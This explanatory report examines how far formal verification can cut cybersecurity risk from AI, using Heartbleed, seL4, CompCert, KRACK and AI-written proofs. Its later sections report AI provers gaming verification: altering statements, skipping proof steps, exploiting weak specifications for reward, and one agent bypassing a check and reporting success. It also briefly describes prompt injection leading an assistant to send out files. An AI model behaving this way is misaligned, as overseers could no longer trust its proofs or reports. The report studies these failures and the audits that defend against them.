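# Can formal verification reduce AI cybersecurity risk? Verifying infrastructure, verifying models, and what experts think

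## What formal verification proves, and the three risks it is asked to reduce

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what the system must or must not do. The method goes back to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and then Tony Hoare showed how to prove facts about a program's behaviour from its text. For a long time, only people who built things like nuclear weapons and vehicle controls used it. Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft have since used it on their own software, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*.

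Formal verification can reduce the cybersecurity risks that AI poses to conventional software. A proof can remove whole classes of flaws, so attackers can't exploit them even with better tools. At present, a proof can establish very little about how an AI model responds to a hostile prompt, mostly because the required behavior is hard to specify. Engineers can state in one line what a web server must never do with its memory, but nobody has specified what text a chatbot must never produce in a form that a proof could use.

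### What goes into a proof

To verify a program, engineers need its code, a description in logic of what it should do, and a formal model, which is a mathematical description of how the code behaves when it runs. Most software has no such description in logic. Its intended behavior is described in a few pages of English or known only to the people who wrote it. The formal model also has to match the code, because otherwise the proof doesn't apply to the program people run. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives three ways to keep them matched. Engineers can generate the code from the model, extract the model from finished code and prove that it captures everything the code can do, or build both together under rules that allow only valid combinations.

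The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the formal model satisfies the specification. For the hardest properties, people write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (called Coq until 2025) that checks every step mechanically. In Rocq, an engineer states a theorem about the code and then supplies tactics, which are commands that each carry out a batch of routine reasoning. Rocq accepts the theorem only when the proof has no gaps. A third party who distrusts the engineer can rerun the check.

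An outsider still has to trust the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. This includes the hardware, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions (unless someone has verified that too), the proof checker, any unverified code that runs alongside, and the assumptions the engineers wrote down. A proof covers only the conditions that its specification and formal model describe, and a condition nobody imagined is unlikely to be among them. Advocates sometimes leave these limits out. An opinion piece in Defense One (2025), for example, wrongly promised that a proof covers whatever conditions a system may face, "even the ones not yet imagined". *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a successful effort by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build verified vehicle software, yet it stresses that results apply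 only where the assumptions hold. The researchers assumed correct hardware and did not consider attackers with physical access.

A proof can miss side channels, which are leaks through timing, power or shared hardware that the program's specification does not describe. An implementation of RSA, a widely used cipher, may provably compute the right answer every time and still leak its secret key to someone who measures how long the answers take. The proof remains valid because it doesn't cover timing. The National Academies use this example, citing David Brumley and Dan Boneh, who showed in 2003 that such an attack was practical over a network.

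Specifications can also fail in more obvious ways. If engineers specify that a service should take a line of input, parse it and execute it, the service can be proven to meet that specification and still execute whatever a stranger sends.

### A server that sends back too much

In April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting web traffic, announced a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. The flaw is small enough to verify by hand.

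Two computers that hold an encrypted connection open can send each other heartbeats. One sends a short message and the other returns an exact copy of its contents, which shows that it is still there. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *RFC 6520*, set the format: one byte for the type of message, two bytes in which the sender states the length of the payload, then the payload, then at least 16 bytes of random padding. Stripped to essentials, and counting bytes from zero, the OpenSSL code that answered a heartbeat did this:

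```
claimed = the number in bytes 1 and 2 of the message
reply   = a new buffer of 1 + 2 + claimed + 16 bytes
copy `claimed` bytes into reply, starting from byte 3 of the message
send reply
```

The code doesn't compare the claimed length with the number of bytes that arrived. A sender who transmits almost nothing but claims 65,535 bytes gets back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory. OpenSSL (2014) put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in its alert *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* that attackers could repeat the request until they had the data they wanted, which might include login credentials and secret keys.

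The code passes ordinary tests. If a tester sends a five-byte payload, claims five bytes and adds the 16 bytes of padding, the message is 24 bytes long, the server copies bytes 3 to 7, and the right five bytes come back. Every test that states the payload's true length passes in the same way and runs all four lines above, so a test-coverage tool would report 100 per cent. Wheeler (2014) points out in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that such a tool can flag a line that no test has run but cannot detect a missing line. Nor can anyone test every input. He calculates that a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and that one fast processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to try them all.

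The standard already had the missing rule in English: if the stated payload length is too large, the receiver must silently discard the message. To turn that into a specification, write *n* for the number of bytes that arrived and *c* for the length the sender claimed. In words, the server replies only if the message has room for the type, the length field, the claimed payload and the minimum padding. In logic, where ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies":

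∀ *n*, *c* : replies(*n*, *c*) → 1 + 2 + *c* + 16 ≤ *n*

A verification tool goes through the code and produces proof obligations, statements that must hold at particular points if the program is to be correct. The copying line yields one at once. It reads *c* bytes starting at byte 3, so the last byte it touches is number *c* + 2, while a message of *n* bytes ends at number *n* − 1. The read stays inside the message only if

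3 + *c* ≤ *n*

To prove this, the tool may use anything the earlier lines have established. They establish that *c* lies between 0 and 65,535, because it was read from two bytes, but not how *c* relates to *n*. The obligation therefore fails, and an automated solver can produce a counterexample, such as *n* = 19 and *c* = 65,535. These values describe a message with a false length in front, an empty payload and 16 bytes of padding. The server would copy the padding and then 65,519 bytes from outside the message.

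The repair, which Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, entered into the OpenSSL code, puts a comparison before the copy:

```
if 1 + 2 + claimed + 16 > received, discard the message
```

Any run that gets past this line satisfies 1 + 2 + *c* + 16 ≤ *n*, so 3 + *c* ≤ *n* − 16 < *n*. This proves the obligation, or "discharges" it, as verifiers say. The specification now holds too, because the code can no longer reply without passing the comparison. Henson also added an earlier check that at least 19 bytes have arrived, because the old code read the length field before checking that the message contained one.

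Even a proof this short has a trusted computing base. It assumes that 1 + 2 + *c* + 16 gives the same result on the machine as in ordinary arithmetic. With the 32-bit integers of an ordinary server, it does. On a small chip with 16-bit integers, the sum for *c* = 65,535 would wrap round from 65,554 to 18. The comparison with 19 would then let the malicious message through, so the proof would not hold for that chip.

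The one-line specification is also weaker than it looks, because a server that never answers a heartbeat satisfies it. To exclude such a server, engineers have to add the standard's other requirement, that the server answer a valid request with an exact copy of its payload. If they prove that the program does everything it should, they have proved functional correctness. Memory safety is a weaker property, which requires only that the program never read or write memory it should not, but it would have been enough to stop Heartbleed.

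Better testing would also have caught the flaw. Wheeler argues that tests with deliberately false lengths would have found it immediately. Typical fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs, missed it because reading too far rarely makes a program crash. But Hanno Boeck showed in 2015 that a fuzzer coupled with a memory checker finds it in six hours. The advantage of proof is that it doesn't depend on a tester or fuzzer trying a false length. A proof of memory safety has to cover every read, whether or not anyone has thought of an attack there.

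### How much work buys how much certainty

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and analysing systems, and full proof is the most demanding of them. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, counts parsing and type checking as formal methods, so a company that advertises its use of them may be doing little more than programming in a typed language. In Fisher and colleagues' ordering of the techniques, those that prove stronger properties also take more effort.

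Type checking is one of the easiest methods to use. Programmers mark each piece of data as a number, text or a list, and the compiler rejects code that mixes them up. This works on programs of any size and takes no special training, but it proves little. In most languages the type checker can establish that *c* is a number, but not that *c* must fit inside *n*. Memory-safe languages make up for this with a check while the program runs, so a heartbeat handler written in one would have stopped with an error instead of leaking data.

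Some analysers prove one or two simple properties of very large programs. Facebook's Infer could process the company's whole mobile code base in four hours and a single change in under ten minutes. To achieve that speed, it proved only the absence of null-pointer exceptions and resource leaks. Many commercial scanners look similar but prove nothing, because they use rules of thumb to find likely flaws and do not promise to find them all. By Wheeler's account, three well-known scanners, Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, would all have missed Heartbleed in normal use.

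A model checker takes a description of a system, given as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and a property that must always hold. It explores the reachable states and either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of moves that violates it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted model checking for systems spread over many machines, where testing kept missing subtle design errors. They explained that people have poor intuitions about one-in-a-million events, and that at Amazon's scale such events happen every second. The technique fails when there are too many states to explore. Engineers therefore often check a simplified design, which means they can't catch mistakes introduced when the design is turned into running code.

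Given the obligation 3 + *c* ≤ *n* and the facts known at that point in the code, an automated solver searches for values that fit the facts but break the obligation. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the obligation. SAT solvers, the basic kind, handle statements built from true-or-false variables. SMT solvers add integers and arrays, which the heartbeat example needs. In the worst case the search takes hopelessly long, but solvers have become much faster in practice. When researchers ran a decade's winning SAT solvers on the same 2011 computer, the best one from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds over 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Solvers still tend to get stuck where a proof needs an idea that a person has to supply, such as a fact that stays true through every pass of a loop.

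Interactive proof is at the far end of the range. People supply the ideas, and a proof assistant checks them. Researchers have used it to verify an operating-system kernel and a C compiler. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues wrote that the method was practical for programs of up to around 100,000 lines and required PhD-level expertise. They also advised against trying to verify existing code, and the National Academies agree that the method suits software designed for proof from the start. OpenSSL was not designed that way, and in 2014 its code was so tangled that specialists gave conflicting accounts of how it managed its own memory. The obligation that Heartbleed violated fits on one line, but verifying the whole library would have been a very large project.

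### Three risks under one name

People use "AI cybersecurity" for several different problems. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a meeting of specialists in April, included a session just to define what AI security includes. For formal verification, the way to sort these problems is by what engineers would have to write in the specification.

One risk is that attackers will use AI against ordinary software, such as the software that runs banks, hospitals and web servers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues gathered examples from every stage of an intrusion, from scouting a target to writing the exploit, and expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. The specification for this risk need not mention AI. It consists of statements like the heartbeat line: the server reads nothing outside the message,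 the vehicle obeys no command without valid credentials. Because ∀ ranges over all inputs, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious one. Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook argue for hardening critical infrastructure this way in *The Great Security Update* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Attackers can still target the trusted computing base and the staff. Guo and colleagues found that AI-driven phishing and deepfakes are already in use on a large scale, and a proof about a server doesn't prevent an employee from reading out a password over the phone.

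Another problem is protecting AI infrastructure, the hardware and conventional software that train, store and run a model. A model here is a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers set during training, often billions of them, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities meant to keep weights and users' data safe even from the most capable states. These facilities would have strictly separated partitions, one-way data links and formally verified protocols for traffic between the partitions.

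A specification here would have to state who may read or change the weights and by which routes information may leave. Engineers can express these rules in logic because they concern files, ports and permissions, though doing so takes more care than the heartbeat line. Under the strictest form of secrecy, nothing an outsider sees may depend on the secret. A model that answers questions violates this because every answer depends on the weights. The specification therefore has to permit the answers, perhaps with a limit on their volume, and forbid all other outlets. If it leaves out timing and power use, information can still leak through those side channels.

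Attacks through a model's inputs are another matter again, because the attacker need not break any conventional software. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them against its user's interest. One can write a specification against jailbreaks that looks as short as the one for heartbeats:

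∀ *x* : ¬harmful(model(*x*))

A proof that a model is safe would have to show that for every input *x*, the model's output is not harmful. The heartbeat condition was a sum that any machine can check, but nobody has a definition of "harmful" that a proof checker could apply to everything a model might write. The same paragraph of chemistry may help one reader with homework and another to cause harm. To prove that a model resists prompt injection, engineers would have to define which words in its input are the user's commands and which are only material to read, and what it means for the model to follow the commands and not the material. Even with these definitions, they would have to prove something about billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identified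 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems and judged most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws.

An incident can involve more than one of these risks. For example, an AI assistant might read an email containing malicious instructions, then use its ordinary access rights to send files to a stranger. Guo and colleagues call such combinations of a model and conventional software "hybrid systems". Nobody can yet specify that the model will ignore the email. But "no file leaves the company without the user's approval" is a requirement on the conventional code, and engineers can try to prove that the code enforces it whatever the model outputs.

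## How verified software has held up against attack and testing

Professional attackers have already tried to break systems in which a small verified part must stay secure no matter what an untrusted part does. In the best-known trial, the untrusted part was a copy of Linux on board a helicopter, and the verified part was the seL4 kernel.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control of the machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can usually take over every program running on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers included only what needs that control, such as separate memory spaces for programs, messages between them, and permissions that determine what each program may use. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The more complex parts of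 an operating system run outside the kernel, and the proof doesn't cover them.

Researchers at an Australian laboratory then called NICTA used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove seL4's C code functionally correct, which also rules out buffer overflows and other memory errors. They then proved that the kernel enforces its permissions, so a program can't change data or gain rights without authority, and that engineers can configure it so that programs in separate partitions can't interfere with each other. Finally, they proved that the machine code matches the behavior of the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

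The seL4 kernel and its proof of functional correctness took about 22 person-years, not counting later proofs. Fisher and colleagues report two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for improving the proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, nearly 50 for each line of code. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, cites an estimate of $350 per line of code, or about $3 million in all. It also cites a finding that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. The operating system's designers therefore split it into small modules with simple specifications and rely on seL4 to isolate them from each other.

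Verification found errors that testing had missed. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the team found 16 bugs in the C code during testing and another 144 during verification. Verification had an advantage, since the proof took over five times as long as the design and programming together. The verified kernel is also fast enough for practical use, needing 227 processor cycles to send a one-way message, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

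### A helicopter with attackers on board

DARPA's HACMS project put seL4 into vehicles and hired professional penetration testers, the Red Team, to attack them. The Red Team had the source code and every design document but no physical access to the vehicles. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

Before the engineers changed anything, the Red Team spent six weeks testing the vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft.

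The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new software, much of it written in a language designed to generate memory-safe C. They proved that the software is memory-safe, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. Jamming can still keep a message from arriving. The Red Team attacked the new software for another six weeks, again with the full source code, and could not break in.

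For the next, harder test, the engineers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground station. The other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application, because real vehicles contain some old software that nobody can replace. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. This time DARPA gave the Red Team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code from inside the vehicle.

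After six weeks, the attackers had not broken out of the partition or disrupted either vehicle's operation. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but it kept flying with all its critical functions intact. In a separate flight test of the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and adding credentials to its radio link would have stopped the first attack without any proofs. The partition test is better evidence for verification, because the attackers were already inside and only the kernel's separation contained them. Still, one team failing for six weeks is limited evidence, and the published account comes partly from DARPA, which paid for the work.

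### Random tests of compilers

A compiler can introduce a bug into a correct program by translating it wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured how often this happens. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. Each program prints a number computed from its final data, so if two compiled versions print different numbers, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the faulty one is usually the one whose result differs from the majority.

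Each program Csmith generates must have only one correct result, because otherwise two correct compilers could produce different results. This was hard to achieve because the C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that make a program meaningless, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between behaviors. Csmith has to avoid these or make sure they don't affect the result.

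In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and mistranslated another without warning. One version of GCC, a standard compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

They also tested CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct in Coq. Its specification is short and requires the machine code to match the source program's behavior. It also works in more than ten independent passes, so Leroy could prove them one at a time. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is why CompCert took three person-years while seL4 took 13, not counting the work on tools.

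Csmith found bugs in CompCert, including some that made it silently produce wrong code. The bugs were in the front end, which reads the source text, and in the formal model of the hardware. Leroy had not proved these parts correct. The proof assumed that the front end read programs correctly and that the model matched the real processor. Leroy's team later fixed and verified the front end.

Csmith found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler it tested, where optimization happens, but none in CompCert's. The blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying they had spent about six CPU-years trying. This is stronger evidence than the helicopter trial because Csmith ran the same test on verified and unverified products. However, code from CompCert runs about 12 per cent slower than code from GCC at a common optimization setting.

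### Replacing Amazon's authorization engine

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) write policies that determine who may do what with their data, and an authorization engine checks each request against them. AWS says the engine handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. By 2019 its engineers found it hard to be sure that complex changes to the engine were safe. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a verified replacement, which they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

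The old engine was written in Java, and the available Java verification tools couldn't verify it. The team therefore wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes proof obligations to an SMT solver, and translated the result into Java. The core of the specification is that the engine allows a request if at least one policy allows it and none denies it, and otherwise denies it. The team proved 52 facts that should follow from the specification, for example that a single matching denial overrides every permission. The specification and proofs take up 11,570 lines and the engine itself 2,751.

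The specification could still be wrong, because the team had to work it out from the old engine's code and documentation. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests and compared the answers, starting with 0.1 per cent of the samples and working up to all of them. The comparison exposed rare cases where the specification missed a subtlety of the old engine. The team went through eight versions, and the last one agreed with the old engine on 10^15 samples, or about eleven and a half days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

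AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 without incident, and it answers about three times as fast as the old one. Proof helped make it faster because the engineers could try an optimization and prove that it didn't change the answers. During the live comparison, they never saw an optimization cause a wrong answer.

These are Amazon's own figures, and they measure speed and agreement with the old engine, not resistance to attack. If the old engine had a bad rule, the new one has it too. The new engine also enforces each customer's policy as written, even if the customer has made a private file public by mistake.

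### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs that proofs had missed in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any server can crash at any time. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing tests, and using a fuzzer that simulated awkward network and file system behavior.

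Eleven were in or around what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs had assumed that this layer behaved in certain ways, and it didn't:

| System | What went wrong | What the developers had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | A request arrived in two pieces and the server crashed | One read from the network returns a whole request |
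| Verdi | A crash while saving a snapshot of the data destroyed the old copy before the new one was safe | The disk operations all happen or none does |
| Verdi | A server that had fallen 500,000 requests behind made the lead server crash when it tried to catch up | Memory for nested function calls never runs out |
| Chapar | A duplicated packet overwrote new data with old | The network delivers each message once |
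| Chapar | Part of an oversized message stayed in a buffer and corrupted later messages | A message that fails to send leaves nothing behind |

The most serious bug for security was also in Verdi. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't check whether the client's data contained any. A client could ask for an item whose name included a line break followed by a second command, and the server would execute both commands. Attackers have used this trick, called command injection, against ordinary software for decades. The proof covered only what the system did with a command after the server had parsed it.

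Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in a sample client program tested the wrong variable and could never fail.

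The other three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier on each file and looked for errors in its output. If the underlying solver crashed, the tool stopped reading before the crash message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The solver did crash, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The proof checking itself had no known flaw.

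The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four mature unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified products are larger and have many more users. Still, it makes sense that the verified parts did better, because a bug can survive there only if the code has a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching one.

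The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted computing base, so developers can test them thoroughly. The researchers built a set of tests that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer.

### A Wi-Fi handshake with a valid proof

When a phone or laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. This "four-way handshake" dates from 2003, and in 2005 researchers proved it secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found that attackers could exploit it to read users' traffic. He described the attack, known as KRACK, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference.

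The phone starts using the new key after it receives the third message. It numbers each packet it sends, and the encryption combines the key with the packet number to produce a stream of bits that hides the contents. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third in case that one was lost. The phone then reinstalls the key and restarts its packet numbering. An attacker positioned between the phone and the access point can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

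Because the packet numbers restart, the phone encrypts two different packets with the same stream of bits. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the packets, *s* for the stream, and ⊕ for the operation that combines them bit by bit. An attacker who records both encrypted packets can compute

(*p*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess the contents of one packet can recover the other without the key.

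Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't contradict the 2005 proof. The proof establishes that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner, and both remain true during the attack. The proof's formal model left out when a device should install the key. Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, provided that no packet number repeats under the same key, but neither proof established that the handshake would prevent such repeats.

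This version of the attack did not work against Windows and iOS because they violated the standard by rejecting a repeated third message, but a related attack on another handshake did. Some versions of Linux and Android were the most vulnerable because they wiped the key from memory after installing it, so the second time they installed an all-zero key.

More detailed formal analysis can find this kind of flaw. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* covers the handshakes and the encryption together, and its formal model was the first detailed enough to detect KRACK. But the researchers built the model after the attack was public, so they already knew what it had to include.

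### What the processor gives away

The isolation proof for seL4 also has a gap, because it assumes that the processor behaves as its formal model describes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of attacks on ordinary processors. The attacks exploit the way a processor saves time by running instructions before it has established whether they should run, then discarding the results if they should not have. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

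Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list, reads the byte at that position, and uses the byte to choose an entry in a table. If an attacker supplies a position outside the list, the check fails and the program returns nothing. But the processor may already have read a secret byte at that position and fetched the matching table entry into the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker can find out which entry was fetched and so learn the byte.

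A proof that this program never reads outside the list is correct for a formal model in which a failed check always stops the read, but a real processor can start the read before the check finishes. A proof that two partitions can't exchange information has the same weakness if its formal model leaves out timing and the cache.

The HACMS results don't show how serious this is, because DARPA excluded hardware attacks and the project's account appeared four months before the disclosure. The gap may matter little for a helicopter, since these attacks reveal data but don't directly give an attacker control of the aircraft. It matters more on a rented server, where an attacker may be running code on the same processor as the victim.

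### How much of real intrusion a proof could prevent

In Verizon's latest yearly report on data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, exploiting a software vulnerability was the most common way for attackers to start a breach, for the first time in the report's 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). According to Security Point Break (2026), 31 per cent of breaches started this way, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, while the share that started with stolen credentials fell to 13 per cent. Part of that fall reflects a change in how Verizon classifies cases. Some of the shift may also come from a different mix of cases, because the number of confirmed breaches in the analysis nearly doubled, from 12,195 to more than 22,000 (SecurityWeek, *Verizon DBIR 2026*).

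Perfect proofs covering all the software involved could have prevented at most about 31 per cent of these break-ins. The rest began in other ways, such as a stolen password or a phishing email, which proofs about code don't address. Proofs also can't stop an administrator from leaving a database open.

Proofs of memory safety alone would prevent fewer break-ins, because they don't rule out flaws such as Verdi's command injection, which had nothing to do with memory. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors, and Google gave a similar share for serious bugs in its Chrome browser in 2020. On Android, where Google has been writing new code in memory-safe languages, the share fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to under 20 per cent in 2025. If memory-safety errors made up between 20 and 70 per cent of the flaws behind Verizon's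 31 per cent, proofs of memory safety would have prevented between 6 and 22 per cent of all the break-ins. This range is rough, because the flaws that attackers exploit may differ from those that Microsoft and Google fix.

Even these estimates assume that organisations replace the vulnerable software. Verizon found that organisations patched more in 2025 but still fell further behind attackers. A company that hasn't installed a free patch is unlikely to switch quickly to a verified product.

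A proof can also limit what attackers do once they are inside, which a count of break-ins doesn't measure. In the last phase of HACMS, the engineers gave the helicopter verified software to keep it within a set area and used seL4 to protect that software from tampering. DARPA then tested it against two threats, a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malware and a camera that arrived with malware already installed. Neither could make the helicopter leave its area. Stolen credentials would be harder to deal with. The engineers had proved that the program's quadcopter acts on every valid message it receives, so it would also obey a thief who had the operator's credentials.

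## How AI is changing the cost of writing proofs

Specialists spent years verifying systems as small as seL4 and Amazon's authorization engine. By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs for real security code in weeks, in some cases for a few dollars per line of code. Verified software is rare partly because proofs have been slow and expensive to write. AI is reducing that obstacle, but there are several others.

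### Why so little software has a proof

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and few people can write such proofs productively. Even stating what to prove can be slow. When mathematicians were checking a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, a team of experts took a month to translate the statement of one intermediate result.

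Larger programs cost disproportionately more. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay that predates the Signal proof described below, combines two findings: proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and specifications grow roughly in step with the code. If a finished project of *L* lines took *P* person-years, a new one of *n* lines would then take about

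*P* × (*n* / *L*)²

seL4 has about 10,000 lines, and its proof took about 20 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many, so the formula gives 20 × 4,000², or 320 million person-years. An estimate from one small kernel can't be precise at that distance, but it shows why hiring more experts was never going to be enough.

Verifiers also need a formal semantics for the programming language, a precise logical account of what each expression means. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, which every vendor extends differently. Researchers who attempted a semantics for it in the 1990s said theirs covered only 40 per cent of the language. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to reason about, which is why the multicore version of seL4 has no proof.

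A finished proof needs upkeep, because each new feature needs its own proof and may break the old ones. A verified program may also have few users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL. Switching would have required them to rewrite their applications, because the two libraries offer different functions. Even coding style caused trouble when Firefox adopted HACL*, a verified cryptographic library. Money is also a problem, because maintainers who verify a free library bear most of the cost while all its users benefit.

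### How an AI system writes a proof

An AI system writes a proof by trial and error. Given the code and a fixed specification, a language model drafts a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks it. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and shows what remains to be proved, and the model revises the draft and resubmits it. This continues until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

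In the repaired Heartbleed code, for example, the model has to prove that 3 + *c* ≤ *n*. Its first draft might use only the fact that *c* lies between 0 and 65,535. The checker would reject that draft and report that the inequality is still unproven. A second draft might use the comparison added in the repair, which guarantees that 1 + 2 + *c* + 16 ≤ *n*, and the checker would accept it. On the original code, no draft would ever pass, because the inequality doesn't always hold.

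For bigger jobs, developers divide the work among several agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. In *QEDIA* (2026), a system for verifying quantum programs, a leader agent sets the exact statements to prove, and subagents write the proofs. The leader accepts a proof only if it proves the statement as originally set. The subagents first try existing lemmas and automation, then edit the proof using Lean's feedback.

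A proof can pass the checker without proving the intended statement, because the model might have changed the statement to something easier or used a command that makes Lean accept a step without proof. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which proves that real-time systems meet their deadlines, therefore audits every finished proof to confirm that the statement hasn't changed and that every step is legitimate. The audit runs in a separate process, so nothing the agent did to its own copy of the proof assistant can affect the result, and users have to trust only the audit and the checker.

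Proof checkers can have flaws too. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a Lean proof that relies on compiled code for its heaviest calculations. Lean accepts the results of such code without its usual check. In a toy example, the researchers compiled that code from an outdated definition and got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's main mathematical library does not allow proofs that use this shortcut. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay advising philanthropies on what to fund, reports more serious flaws. Its author used an AI model trained for hacking to test several verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs, which let a tool accept something false, in Rocq, Verus, Kani and the solver Z3. Of the tools the essay names, only ACL2 had none. An AI system that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept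 is more likely than a person to come across such a bug.

### What the loop can't correct

The checker compares a proof with a specification but has no way to check the specification itself, so the loop can still succeed when the specification is wrong.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software and proved it correct in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. One program put parts in the wrong order when deriving its encryption keys but still met every proof obligation. Another program, an encoder for post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography, was correct for only one of its possible settings. In a third case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

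Training can make this worse. Tan rewarded open-source models whenever Dafny's verifier accepted their programs, and the share of the reward they earned rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. He then found that the models had learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that satisfied them without doing the task, much as a server that never answers satisfies the one-line rule against Heartbleed. After he removed the badly specified tasks and let the models retry with feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The task sets differ, so the gap between 58 and 31 doesn't measure the effect of weak specifications exactly, but benchmark scores for verified code depend on how good the specifications are.

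### From benchmarks to production code

How the system organizes its search for a proof matters a good deal. In another experiment, Tan kept the same model and changed only the program around it, so that it split each Lean proof into smaller goals and repaired the failures. On a small pilot set, the pass rate rose from 46.2 per cent with simple retries to 69.2 per cent. On a larger set called VERINA, the method solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Tan also built a benchmark from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, but his early results on it were weak.

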